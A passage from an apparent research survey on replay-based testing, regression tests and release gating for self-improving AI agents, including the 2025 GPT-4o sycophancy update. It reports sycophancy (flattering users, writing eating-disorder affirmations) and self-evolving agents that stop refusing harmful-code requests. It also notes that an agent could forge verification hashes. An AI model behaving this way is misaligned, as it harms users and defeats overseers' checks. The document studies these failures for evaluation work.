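FGSE's use of old runs also causes problems when the rules of the environment change. If the shop extended its return period from thirty days to sixty, the stored runs would still record a refund on day 45 as a mistake, and the check could block the revision the new policy required. Ma, Qian and colleagues suggest giving old runs less weight over time. If a policy changes on a known date, the shop could correct or remove the affected records that day.

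## Regimes: replaying recorded work before promotion

Skill-V checks its revisions against stored runs without repeating any task. In other tests, the changed agent repeats the old tasks. Developers call both of these "replay", a word they use for several methods that need different records and support different conclusions.

### Four methods called replay

Suppose the shop has recorded every message, tool call and reply from the order system in the kettle conversation. The table shows four ways to use the recording.

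| Method | What runs again | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction | The old run, from stored responses | Which policy the agent had read when it refused the refund |
| Re-running old tasks | The changed agent, from the customer's first message | Whether the agent now decides the case correctly |
| Counterfactual replay | The old run from a saved point, with one decision altered | Whether looking up the damage policy would have changed the result |
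| Reweighting | Nothing | How well an agent that approved such refunds more often would have scored, if the old agent sometimes approved them |

Exact reproduction requires a log of everything the run depended on. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records every observation, conclusion and rule change in an append-only log and computes the agent's current state from it. To reproduce a run, ActiveGraph reads the stored responses of the model and tools instead of calling them again. *L3M* (2026) describes using a similar log to rewind an agent or branch off a second copy by computing the state from an earlier part of the log.

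A successful reproduction is good evidence that the record is complete and that the reported score follows from it. It doesn't show how a changed agent would behave. It also can't show how much the old agent's results vary, because a stored response is the same every time.

Re-running old tasks with new model calls tests the changed agent as long as something can respond to whatever the agent does, which a plain recording often cannot. In the kettle conversation, the old agent refused the refund and the customer complained. If the changed agent first asks when the kettle arrived, the recording contains no answer, and the customer's next message objects to a refusal that never happened. Any score from that point on would be based on a conversation that could not have taken place.

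Small differences soon make a changed agent's runs diverge from the recording. If the agent repeats the recorded action 95% of the time at each step, about 60% of its runs still match the recording after ten steps, and about 36% after twenty.

The remedy is to rerun everything after the first difference. To find the step that caused a failure, *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, keeps the steps before it and reruns all the later ones. To do the same, the shop would need a test copy of its order system and a simulated customer, and its results would depend on how realistic both were.

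### How Regimes tests a repair

A recording stays valid longer if the agent only reads it. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an improvement system, built on ActiveGraph, for an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The agent's answers do not change the history, so every version of the agent can take the same test.

The questions come from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark that lists which parts of each history contain the evidence. When the agent answers wrongly, a program uses this list to diagnose the failure. The agent may not have found the evidence, or may have found it but dropped it for lack of space. Most often, the model was given the evidence and still answered wrongly.

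Each diagnosis leads to one part of the agent's pipeline: how it scores passages, how it selects and orders them, or what instructions it gives the model that reads them. A language model then writes a repair for that part only, and the repair must pass four checks in turn:

1. A program inspects the code without running it. For example, a repair may add at most 2,000 characters to the instructions.
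2. The repair runs in a sandbox without crashing.
3. On the 50 questions that supplied the failures, the targeted kind of failure becomes less common and the overall score does not fall.
4. On 100 held-out questions, the score is no lower than it was without the repair.

The log records each diagnosis, repair, test result and decision, so a reviewer can trace a line in the agent's instructions back to the failures that prompted it.

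Nakajima ran the system on five random splits of the benchmark's 500 questions. The table shows results on the held-out questions.

| Split | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Repairs promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 | 6 |

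Four splits gained between five and ten points and the fifth gained one. Only the gains in A and B pass a conventional paired test, and only A passes after a correction for running five tests. Four promotion decisions in split A relied on the same 100 questions, so its gain is probably somewhat overstated. The splits also overlap, so they are not independent experiments. Still, all five splits improved, which is reasonable evidence of a modest improvement.

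It is less clear whether the diagnosis contributed to this improvement, because Nakajima did not test a version in which the model saw the same failures without a diagnosis. The diagnostic program also needs the benchmark's list of evidence, which a shop would not have for live conversations.

### What the held-out questions added

Of 44 repairs, the check on the original 50 questions rejected 27, the held-out check rejected two, and the code inspection rejected one. The system promoted the other 14. The paper says the held-out check rejected many repairs that fitted only the questions they came from, but its own counts suggest a smaller role.

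The held-out questions were more useful for measuring the gain. In an earlier run, a repair raised accuracy by 18 points on the 50 questions that had guided it, but by only four points on the held-out ones. Without the held-out questions, a developer would have expected the 18-point gain. The repair included clauses written around particular questions, such as one about counting weddings. The held-out check did not remove these clauses, because it can only accept or reject a whole repair.

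A rule can also pass the held-out check but be too broad. One repair promoted in split B was an instruction to use the most recent value for any question in the "knowledge-update" category. That is correct for a changed address, but the category also included a question about how many times someone had worn a pair of shoes. Answering it required adding up several occasions, and with the repair the model began to get it wrong.

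In early runs, the system installed its repairs to the instructions in a part of the software that the test never read, so each repair showed no gain and the system discarded it. The paper's automated software tests had all passed despite this fault. A developer can catch this kind of fault by first testing a change with an obvious, known effect.

Nakajima's work also shows that exact reproduction has limits. Two early runs recorded only total scores, and replaying their logs could not recover which answers had changed. For the later runs, outsiders can recompute the statistics from the published results for each question, but they cannot reproduce the model's answers, because Nakajima has not published the stored responses and calling the model again may produce different ones.

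### Promotions after the gains had stopped

On split E, the agent began with only six wrong answers among the 50 questions, which left little to repair. The system still promoted six repairs. Five of them changed the instructions, and their reported gains on the held-out questions were 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. The agent finished one point above its starting score.

The acceptance rule allowed any repair that did not lower the held-out score. Nakajima estimates that an unchanged agent's score varies by two to four points between fresh runs. The last two repairs therefore had no effect on the score that could be distinguished from noise, and they made the instructions longer.

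The comparison may also have been faulty. Nakajima describes each gain as an improvement over the version in use just before the repair. In split A, the four reported gains were 8, 5, 8 and 10 points, which together would bring accuracy to an impossible 109%. Nakajima says the gains did not accumulate because later repairs worked on the same questions as earlier ones. But the last figure in both splits equals the total gain for the run, so each figure may instead be the gain over the original agent. If so, the fourth change to the instructions in split E passed because it matched the original agent, even though it had wiped out a nine-point gain. GRASP avoids this error by scoring the current agent again before it tests new candidates.

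Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about two points and stopping when gains level off. The two-point requirement would have rejected the last two repairs in split E. A final test on a third set of questions, not used in any earlier decision, would give a fairer estimate of the total gain.

### Self-Regression-Test: keeping tests from earlier versions

Regimes tests each repair on a general sample of questions. *Self-Regression-Test* instead gives every skill its own small set of tests and keeps applying them as the skill changes.

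A language model writes eight tests for each skill from up to 64 past runs. Some check the result, such as the amount of a refund. Others check the steps, such as whether the agent read the policy before deciding. The rest check that the agent does not repeat mistakes seen in failed runs. Programs handle every check they can, and five language-model votes decide the checks that depend on meaning.

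Checking the steps can reveal damage that doesn't show in the results. In the paper's example, a search skill removes duplicate passages before ranking the rest. An edit improves the ranking but accidentally drops the first step. The answers stay the same wherever there are no duplicates, so a test that checks only the answers could miss the dropped step.

An edit that passes all eight tests enters the library. If it fails more than half of them on points marked critical, the system rejects it. Otherwise, the skill writer gets up to three attempts to repair the edit against the same tests. When the researchers instead let new tests depend on the edit under repair, 24% of repaired versions damaged older abilities, compared with 9% under fixed tests.

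The researchers added these tests to four skill-editing systems on three benchmarks. Final accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher than without the tests, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. Old abilities still declined, but by an average of 5.0 points instead of 13.9.

Keeping tests mainly saved running time. When the researchers wrote eight new tests for every edit, the agent retained its old abilities slightly better, but checking added 23.1% to the running time, compared with 14.0% for kept tests. When both methods had the same budget, kept tests did better because the budget allowed only four new tests per edit.

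#### Stored outputs as tests

A simpler regression test stores the old output and requires the new version to reproduce it exactly. If the shop's test stored "We have refunded £30 to your card", an agent that wrote "Your £30 refund is on its way" would fail despite making the right decision.

The researchers compared the two approaches over 300 edits. They showed one wording of each task to the system and kept three others hidden.

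| Tests used to judge edits | Pass rate on the visible wording | Pass rate on hidden wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs, exact match | 97.2% | 71.0% |
| Self-Regression-Test | 96.1% | 90.3% |

Edits checked against stored outputs reproduced the visible examples but did not reliably preserve the underlying ability. Requiring exact matches also blocked useful changes. When the researchers required them for results within their own system, the share of rejected edits rose from 14% to 33%, and accuracy on new tasks fell by almost seven points.

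#### What the kept tests missed

After an accepted edit, performance got worse on 4% of the old tasks that the tests covered and 18% of those they did not. A new skill has no past runs to draw tests from, so the system admits it untested. If the shop's agent wrote the kettle rule as a new skill, the rule would go straight into use.

The researchers also applied the method to 204 changes that people had made to a public collection of skills. Of these, 23 broke something and later needed a fix. The tests would have rejected seven of the 23, sent four for repair and let 12 through. They would also have rejected nine changes that never needed a fix. This is useful evidence from real edits, but it comes from one project, and some damage may have gone unfixed.

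### Replaying a run with one decision removed

Re-running a task shows whether the whole agent succeeds, but not whether a particular rule contributed. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, used counterfactual replay to determine this for a simulated warehouse robot.

The robot could follow a route but often became stuck. A language model monitored its status and could tell it to find another route, wait, turn, or call a person. When the model gave the same advice in more than one episode, the system stored it as a rule, so the robot could act without querying the model again.

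One early rule required the robot to wait whenever a pedestrian was in its way. An automatic judge scored each intervention by whether the robot made progress soon afterwards. Waiting almost always scored well, because pedestrians usually walk on. But many of them would have cleared the route before the robot reached them, so the robot had stopped unnecessarily.

After each episode, the system ran the simulation again with one intervention replaced by an instruction to continue. It labelled the intervention needed if the robot failed or arrived clearly later without it, unnecessary if the robot arrived at about the same time, and harmful if the robot did better. The system retired a rule once ten of its interventions had been labelled unnecessary or harmful, provided that almost none had been labelled needed.

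In all three runs of the experiment, the system retired the waiting rule in the sixth episode. No replay had shown that the rule was needed.

| System | Learning layouts handled correctly (of 200) | Waits ordered | Unseen layouts handled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by people | 197 | 148 | 95 |
| Learned rules only | 192 | 517 | 92 |
| Learned rules with the judge's scores | 194 | 505 | 92.7 |
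| Learned rules with scores and replay | 198 | 351 | 94.7 |

Replay clearly removed a bad rule and reduced waiting. The advantage on unseen layouts is less certain, since the three runs with replay scored 96, 92 and 96. The language model also taught a retired rule again in two runs where the robot drove the same layouts repeatedly, even though the model had received a record of the rule's failures.

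### The estimate and its assumption

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, set out the calculation behind this kind of replay. Save the full state just before a decision. Restore it twice, take the original action once and an alternative once, and let the same unchanged agent finish both runs. If Y⁺ is the final score with the original action and Y⁻ the score with the alternative, the difference is

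D = Y⁺ − Y⁻.

The average of D over many pairs estimates how much better the decision was than that alternative. Suppose the shop restores its test system to the moment before the kettle decision. The support agent succeeds in 17 of 20 runs when it looks up the damage policy and in 9 of 20 when it does not. The lookup then raises the success rate by an estimated 40 percentage points.

With 100 pairs, a cautious bound in the paper places the true value within 27 points of that estimate with 95% confidence. Getting within ten points takes 738 pairs. The usual margin of error would be narrower, but a single pair still provides very little evidence.

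The calculation also assumes that the restored state matches the original, including hidden details such as the tools' internal counters, the search index version and the state of any random-number generator. If the index has changed since the original run, a difference in score may come from the index instead of the decision. Meng and colleagues prove that if the restored runs differ from the intended ones with probability up to δ in each branch, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2δ. A 5% mismatch in each branch could therefore produce an error of ten points.

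Ceder and colleagues checked their replays against the recordings frame by frame. The robot's controller worked under a time limit, so a busy computer could change its behaviour. Between 98% and 99% of replays matched the recordings up to the altered decision, and the researchers discarded the rest. The robot received no other help for 50 steps after the removed intervention, and then the handwritten rules took over. The labels therefore do not measure exactly what would have happened under the learned rules if only that one intervention had been removed.

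Repeated attempts can also lead to blaming the wrong step for a failure. *CausalFlow* tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If a fresh run would succeed 20% of the time anyway, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one success, even if the step was irrelevant. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much changing a step shifts the distribution of outcomes.

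Meng and colleagues used their estimates to train a model that answers questions from several documents. On one benchmark, the model gave the right answer with complete evidence 56.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a method with the same access to replay. But the benefit of comparing two branches depends on accurate scores. On another benchmark, corrupting 20% of the verifier's labels reduced the result from 36.8% to 30.2% and removed almost all the advantage.

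### Estimating results from logs alone

Before language-model agents, researchers developed a way to evaluate a new policy without running it. They took the recorded results of the old policy and gave more weight to actions that the new one would choose more often:

estimated score = average of (new probability / old probability) × recorded score.

Suppose the support agent sent 10% of damage claims, chosen at random, to a supervisor, who decided 95% of them correctly. The agent decided the rest and was right 75% of the time, for an overall score of 77%. A new version would send half of all claims to the supervisor. Each recorded supervisor case then counts five times, each of the others counts about 0.56 times, and the estimated score is 85%.

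This estimate depends on a few cases, since a tenth of the log supplies half of the weight. With 500 claims, its standard error is about six points. The problem grows quickly in longer tasks because the weights multiply. A run of ten decisions, each twice as likely under the new policy, gets a weight of 1,024. And if the old agent never approved a damage claim after day 30, no weighting can show what would happen if such a claim were approved.

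In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned such estimates into a cautious rule for adopting new policies. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the rule as choosing the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound, and keeping the current policy if no bound exceeds its value. With 500 claims, the lower 95% bound for the new support agent is about 75%, so the shop would keep the old one. With 2,000 claims, the bound rises to about 80%, so it would adopt the new one.

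These bounds use a normal approximation, which can fail when a few cases carry very large weights. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that the 2015 work called policies accepted using such bounds only "semi-safe". *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) used stricter bounds, which need more data, to decide when to deploy a new model.

Combining the log with a predictive model can reduce the uncertainty. Meng and colleagues use this idea to save on replays. They predict the value of every decision, replay a random subset, and correct the prediction with

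d + (D − d)/q

for each decision they replay, where d is the prediction and q is the chance of being replayed. For a decision with d = 0.2, D = 1 and q = 0.25, the corrected value is 3.4 if they replay it and 0.2 if they do not. The average, 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2, is exactly 1. The correction works only if the system records the true value of q.

The same requirement limits reweighting for deployed agents. The log must record both what the agent did and how likely it was to do it.

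### Stale archives

An archive can preserve mistakes as well as skills. Self-Regression-Test measured this by taking 60 skills with faulty outputs, recording those outputs as correct, and then proposing the right fixes. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes. Dropping any test that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%. This requires knowing the correct answer, which the shop often learns only when a supervisor reviews a case.

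Tests also become less relevant as an agent's work changes. A fixed test set covered 71% of old tasks by the end of the experiment, and accuracy on those tasks fell by 10.6 points. Rewriting the tests every 50 rounds raised coverage to 86% and reduced the drop in accuracy to 7.3 points. New tests came only from versions that had already passed, so a candidate's own behaviour could not become the standard for judging it.

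Moving or merging an archive can change an agent's decisions even when every record survives. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of memory systems to choose the action with the best total score. Both systems in each pair made the same choices from the original test histories. The researchers then moved the records to different positions, keeping each action with its score. One type of system never changed its decisions, while the other changed between 54% and 80% of them. Anyone who merges two archives should therefore check the agent's decisions before and after the merge, as well as its overall accuracy.

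### Actions that a replay cannot undo

Meng and colleagues say that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a reproducible emulator, such as a test payment system that moves no money.

Isolation prevents harm during the test, but the test may still miss harm that the change would cause in service. In the Self-Regression-Test experiments, the tests missed 11% of ordinary harmful edits, 34% of edits that left a lasting change affecting later calls, and 47% of edits that triggered an irreversible outside action, such as sending a message before checking it. Each test began from a clean state, which hid effects that build up between tasks. The shop should therefore also limit what the agent can do in service, for example by requiring approval for large refunds, even if a new rule performs well in replay.

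### Promotion records and private data

A promotion decision is easier to review if the system keeps the evidence for it. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes storing an evidence bundle with every promoted skill. The proposed system, ASG-SI, would record the tool calls, the results of each test, the versions of the verifier and test environment, and hashes, which are short codes computed from files. If someone later alters a file, its hash no longer matches.

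With such a record, another team could repeat the test that justified a promotion, or run it again after the shop changes its model. The protection depends on keeping the agent away from the verifier and the evidence, because an agent that could rewrite both a file and its recorded hash could make a false result look genuine. Huang and Huang built a small prototype for tasks with exact answers but report no measurements of whether the system improves decisions.

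Some evidence suggests that test records help reviewers. In the Self-Regression-Test study, 18 software-engineering students judged whether edits to skills were harmful. With only the text of the change, they were right 54.8% of the time. When they also saw the tests, accuracy rose to 84.6% and median review time fell from 95 to 61 seconds.

Complete records also contain private data. The kettle recording might include the customer's name, address and photographs. Huang and Huang recommend limiting who can see such evidence, how much of it the system stores and for how long. Their bundles can hold a hash in place of a large tool output, but a hash can only verify a copy that someone has kept. If the shop deletes the conversation at the customer's request, it can no longer reproduce the run from the hash. It could still test later versions of the agent on an invented case with the same dates,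 damage and policy.

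## The 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy update: evidence for a trait change

Replaying an old refund request is a good test of a rule because a program can compare the refund with the policy. Checking whether an agent has become too eager to please is much harder. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more flattering, and withdrew the update within days. Although OpenAI's developers made this change, rather than the agent itself, the case is relevant to the evidence needed before adopting a change because OpenAI later described what its tests had shown and why it released the update anyway.

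Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

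### What OpenAI changed and tested

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o in two stages. The model first learns from examples of good responses. It then writes its own responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as fresher data and changes to memory.

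OpenAI believes the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but neither post reports a test that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

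Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

- Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, covering areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, looked good overall.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial measured ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use.
- Some of the experts who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

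The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The expert testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy either, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against a vague doubt, and it released the update.

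The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and restoring the old model could not undo the effects of any advice they had already followed.

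A larger user trial would probably not have prevented this, because it would have measured the wrong thing more precisely, namely how much users liked the new model. PACE has the same weakness. If a win means that a user preferred the new response, PACE will work as designed and still promote a more flattering model. OpenAI also evaluated the changes in combination, but this was not enough because the evaluation did not measure sycophancy.

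### The new release rules

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and formally approve each model's behaviour before launch. Problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgment and the user trial looked good. The company also planned an opt-in early test phase for users and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

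Letting testers' doubts block a launch addresses the decision that went wrong. It will also delay some good updates, since experienced testers can dislike a harmless change of style. OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be to block a launch. Developers can make such doubts more useful by testing them. If a tester thinks the model agrees too readily, the developer can write prompts that would reveal this and run both the old and new versions on them before deciding.

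### How far users' ratings were to blame

Training on human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy, although it is the usual explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three benchmarks, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. By the end of training on example responses, before any preference training, each model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons between model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points.

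These results do not refute OpenAI's account. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training did not use live ratings from a chat service. GPT-4o could have acquired most of its sycophancy early and still become more sycophantic when OpenAI added the new reward signal. But the study suggests that removing users' ratings from training would not be enough to prevent the problem, so a developer should test for sycophancy after every stage of training.

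One of the largest increases followed training that seems unrelated to flattery. After preference training, OLMo 3's developers trained the model further on tasks whose answers a program can check. The share of responses in which it sided with the user's stated opinion then rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

### Why traits are harder to gate than procedures

Sycophancy has no specific trigger, so the shop would have to look for it across all kinds of conversation. Suppose the shop's support agent gives in to unjustified demands in 2% of conversations, and an update raises this to 4%. The shop would need to grade about 1,140 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a conventional test at the 5% level. If it used prompts written to provoke the behaviour, and these raised the rates to 30% and 45%, about 160 conversations per version would be enough. But the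 shop could not tell from those prompts how often ordinary customers would encounter the problem, so it would need both kinds of evidence.

Users may also reward sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make responses look better without improving them. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people often preferred a well-written sycophantic response. A customer's rating of a flattering answer cannot be corrected using a policy or order record, and the customer may not discover that the advice was bad until months later, if ever.

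Scores on a set of tasks can rise while a trait gets worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* has the clearest measurements of this in agents that change themselves.

### Safety losses in self-changing agents

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for unintended harm that arises as an agent improves itself. They tested changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The coding agent that began refusing fewer requests for harmful code had changed only its memory. Refusals also fell in an agent that changed only its workflow.

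| What changed | What the agent learned from | Requests refused before | Requests refused after | With an added safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three rounds of software repair | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 20 rounds of programming problems | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The two experiments used different models, which helps to explain the different starting rates. The new workflow had the model make three separate attempts at a task, then used another step to combine them into one answer. On harmful requests, this step tended to select the most detailed attempt, such as a working malicious program rather than a harmless simulation of one. A reviewer reading the workflow would have found nothing wrong with it, and the programming problems used to select it contained no harmful requests.

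When the team trained models on self-generated data, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, whereas the service agent collapsed suddenly after one well-rated refund. A developer could detect a gradual decline with regular tests, but a single bad memory can cause harm between tests, so each change to memory needs its own check.

In the experiments on tools, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. Across eight models and 25 cases, agents carried out 65.5% of these second tasks unsafely. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in public software they were adopting as a tool. The best model refused only 7.3% of such projects, although an instruction to assess safety first raised this to 69.0%.

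None of the fixes tested fully solved the problem. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level. In the hand-written cases where past success tempted an agent to act against a customer or business, telling the agent to treat memories as reference material reduced unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Measuring sycophancy before release

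OpenAI has since started measuring sycophancy and training against it. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages that might elicit a bad response, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were less common by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

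The fall in sycophancy in live use is the more useful result, because OpenAI graded a random sample of responses instead of asking whether users liked them. The offline score could overstate the improvement if the same grader also supplied the training reward, since the model might then have learned to score well with that grader.

OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and later began simulating long conversations, where a problem may develop gradually. The simulations appear in *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for new default models that ChatGPT received in August 2026. The report includes a test for emotional reliance but no separate one for sycophancy.

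In that release, too, different kinds of evidence conflicted. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. This was a better reason than OpenAI had in 2025, because the trials tested for the harmful behaviour itself. But trials can miss rare harms, and the simulations were deliberately difficult so that they would expose such harms.

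#### One trait, several measures

Sycophancy covers several behaviours that do not always change together. The benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used measure three of them: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, siding with the user's stated opinion, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. The final version of the model Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers less often than the version at the end of training on example responses (45.7% of the time, down from 50.9%), but it sided with users' opinions more often (93.5%, up from 84.8%). A gate with only one of these tests could therefore have shown either a fall or a rise in sycophancy, depending on the test.

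Small details of a test also affect its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, the benchmark in which users object to a model's answer. SycEval had reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it. But the early objections always proposed a particular answer, while the milder late ones only expressed doubt. When Gupta and colleagues added a proposed answer to the late objections, the share of responses that matched the user's claim rose by between 14.1 and 49.5 percentage points. With this difference removed, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

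Just moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question made one small model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. A developer comparing two versions of an agent should therefore use identical prompts for both, and repeat the comparison with several wordings in case the versions react differently to a particular wording.

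Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each question. If a model gives in 20% of the time, its most likely response is still to keep its answer, so a test that uses only that response would detect no sycophancy. They also recommend separating cases where the model abandons a correct answer from those where it corrects a mistake, because otherwise a model that keeps its answers even when they are wrong would look like an improvement.

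Yang and colleagues describe a test for sycophancy that needs no correct answer. It takes a personal dispute from an online forum and retells it from the other person's side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong counts as sycophantic. The shop could do something similar with a dispute between a customer and a courier, and check whether the support agent blames whoever is absent.

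### Scoring an edit without running the agent

Behavioural tests take time, so a quick check that flags suspicious edits would be useful. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) developed one for skill files in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. The check uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

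The method treats a trait as a direction in this space of numbers:

1. Convert the old and new versions of a skill into lists of numbers, and scale each to the same length.
2. Subtract the old list from the new one and scale the difference, d, to length 1.
3. From edits that people have labelled between −1 (less of the trait) and 1 (more of it), fit a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, that predict the label.
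4. Score a new edit as d · w + b. A positive score means more of the trait.

Leshin and colleagues tested the method on one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords. They wrote altered versions of 63 public skills, making 68 labelled pairs. When they predicted each pair from the other 67, the method got the direction right for 62 (91.2%). A set of keyword rules got 63.2% right. GPT-5.4, asked directly whether each edit increased the trait, got all 68 right.

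The method is faster than GPT-5.4 and, unlike it, always gives the same edit the same score. Its accuracy on real edits is uncertain, because the researchers wrote every test edit to clearly raise or lower the trait. Most real edits do neither, and the 91.2% figure does not measure how many of those would cause false alarms. The method also ignores an edit's size, since step 2 keeps only its direction.

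A more basic limit is that the method checks a skill's text, not the agent's behaviour. It might flag a new instruction to collect passwords, but strategies distilled from ordinary software repair can weaken refusals even though their text may contain nothing suspicious. The method is therefore better for choosing which edits to test first than for approving them.

### Personality shifts after events

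Asking an agent about its own personality is another easy but poor measure. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models play 100 invented characters. Each character completed a standard personality questionnaire, experienced a life event such as marriage or unemployment, wrote a reflection on it, and retook the questionnaire. The researchers compared the changes with those found in long-term studies of people.

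The characters changed about as often on traits where the human studies show no clear effect as on traits where they show one. Where the studies show a direction, the models' typical shift matched it in 14 of 27 combinations of event and trait, about as often as expected by chance. Every model made retired characters more conscientious on balance, whereas people tend to become less conscientious when they retire.

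These shifts were more than random variation. In further tests with eight models, they were 1.6 to 9 times as large as the changes between two questionnaires with no event in between, and they mostly kept the same direction when the researchers reworded the event. But changes in questionnaire scores barely predicted changes in the characters' choices in practical scenarios. The correlation was between 0.003 and 0.105, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

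An agent can change consistently after an event even if the event does not justify the change. If the support agent becomes more cautious after a fraud case, its developer should not assume that caution was the right lesson, or that its other traits stayed the same. Because the questionnaire barely predicted choices, the developer should measure caution from the agent's refund decisions.

### Emergi-PersonaOS: evidence for changing a character

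*Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that requires evidence before an agent's character can change. The system is meant for agents that keep a consistent personality over a long time, such as companions and tutors. It stores lasting beliefs about the character in three groups: general traits, such as extraversion; needs, values, goals and strategies; and the character's life story. It records the character's current state separately, so being angry in one conversation does not make the character an angry person.

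A lasting change goes through several steps:

1. After an important event, or at a scheduled review, a language model considers whether the situation, a particular relationship or a poor strategy could explain the new behaviour.
2. If a lasting change explains it better, the model proposes an edit to specific beliefs, with the supporting events and the situations where the edit should apply.
3. The system checks the evidence for and against the edit, and counts several summaries of one event as a single piece of evidence.
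4. It runs two copies of the agent from the same saved state, one with the old beliefs and one with the new. The tests include situations where the edit should matter, similar ones, and ones where it should have no effect.
5. If the edit passes, it takes effect between turns of the conversation. Otherwise, the system rejects or postpones it and can reconsider when new evidence arrives.

The stated scope keeps a narrow experience from changing a broad trait. For example, working well with one colleague might justify a new way of dealing with that colleague, but making the character more extraverted would require evidence from many situations over a longer time. Tests outside the scope resemble FGSE's falsification probes, applied to a character instead of a rule.

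Fu and colleagues tested the system on the main character of the television series *Young Sheldon*. They built his initial beliefs from the first season and reviewed them at the end of each of the other six, and every review led to a revision. A separate process, given the same evidence, also recommended a revision each time, but a system that approved every proposal would have matched those recommendations just as often. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the reviews would leave a character unchanged when he should stay the same.

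It also did not test a change to a general trait. All six revisions concerned needs, values or strategies, and most specified when an existing belief applied. In one, the boy learned to accept a restriction temporarily when his mother intervened, while still arguing his case with facts. The system rated the evidence as limited because it came from two episodes, both with other possible explanations. It then narrowed the revision to similar family situations and adopted it.

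To measure the effect of each revision, the researchers scored how well the character's responses matched the intended change, from 0 to 1.

| Season | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

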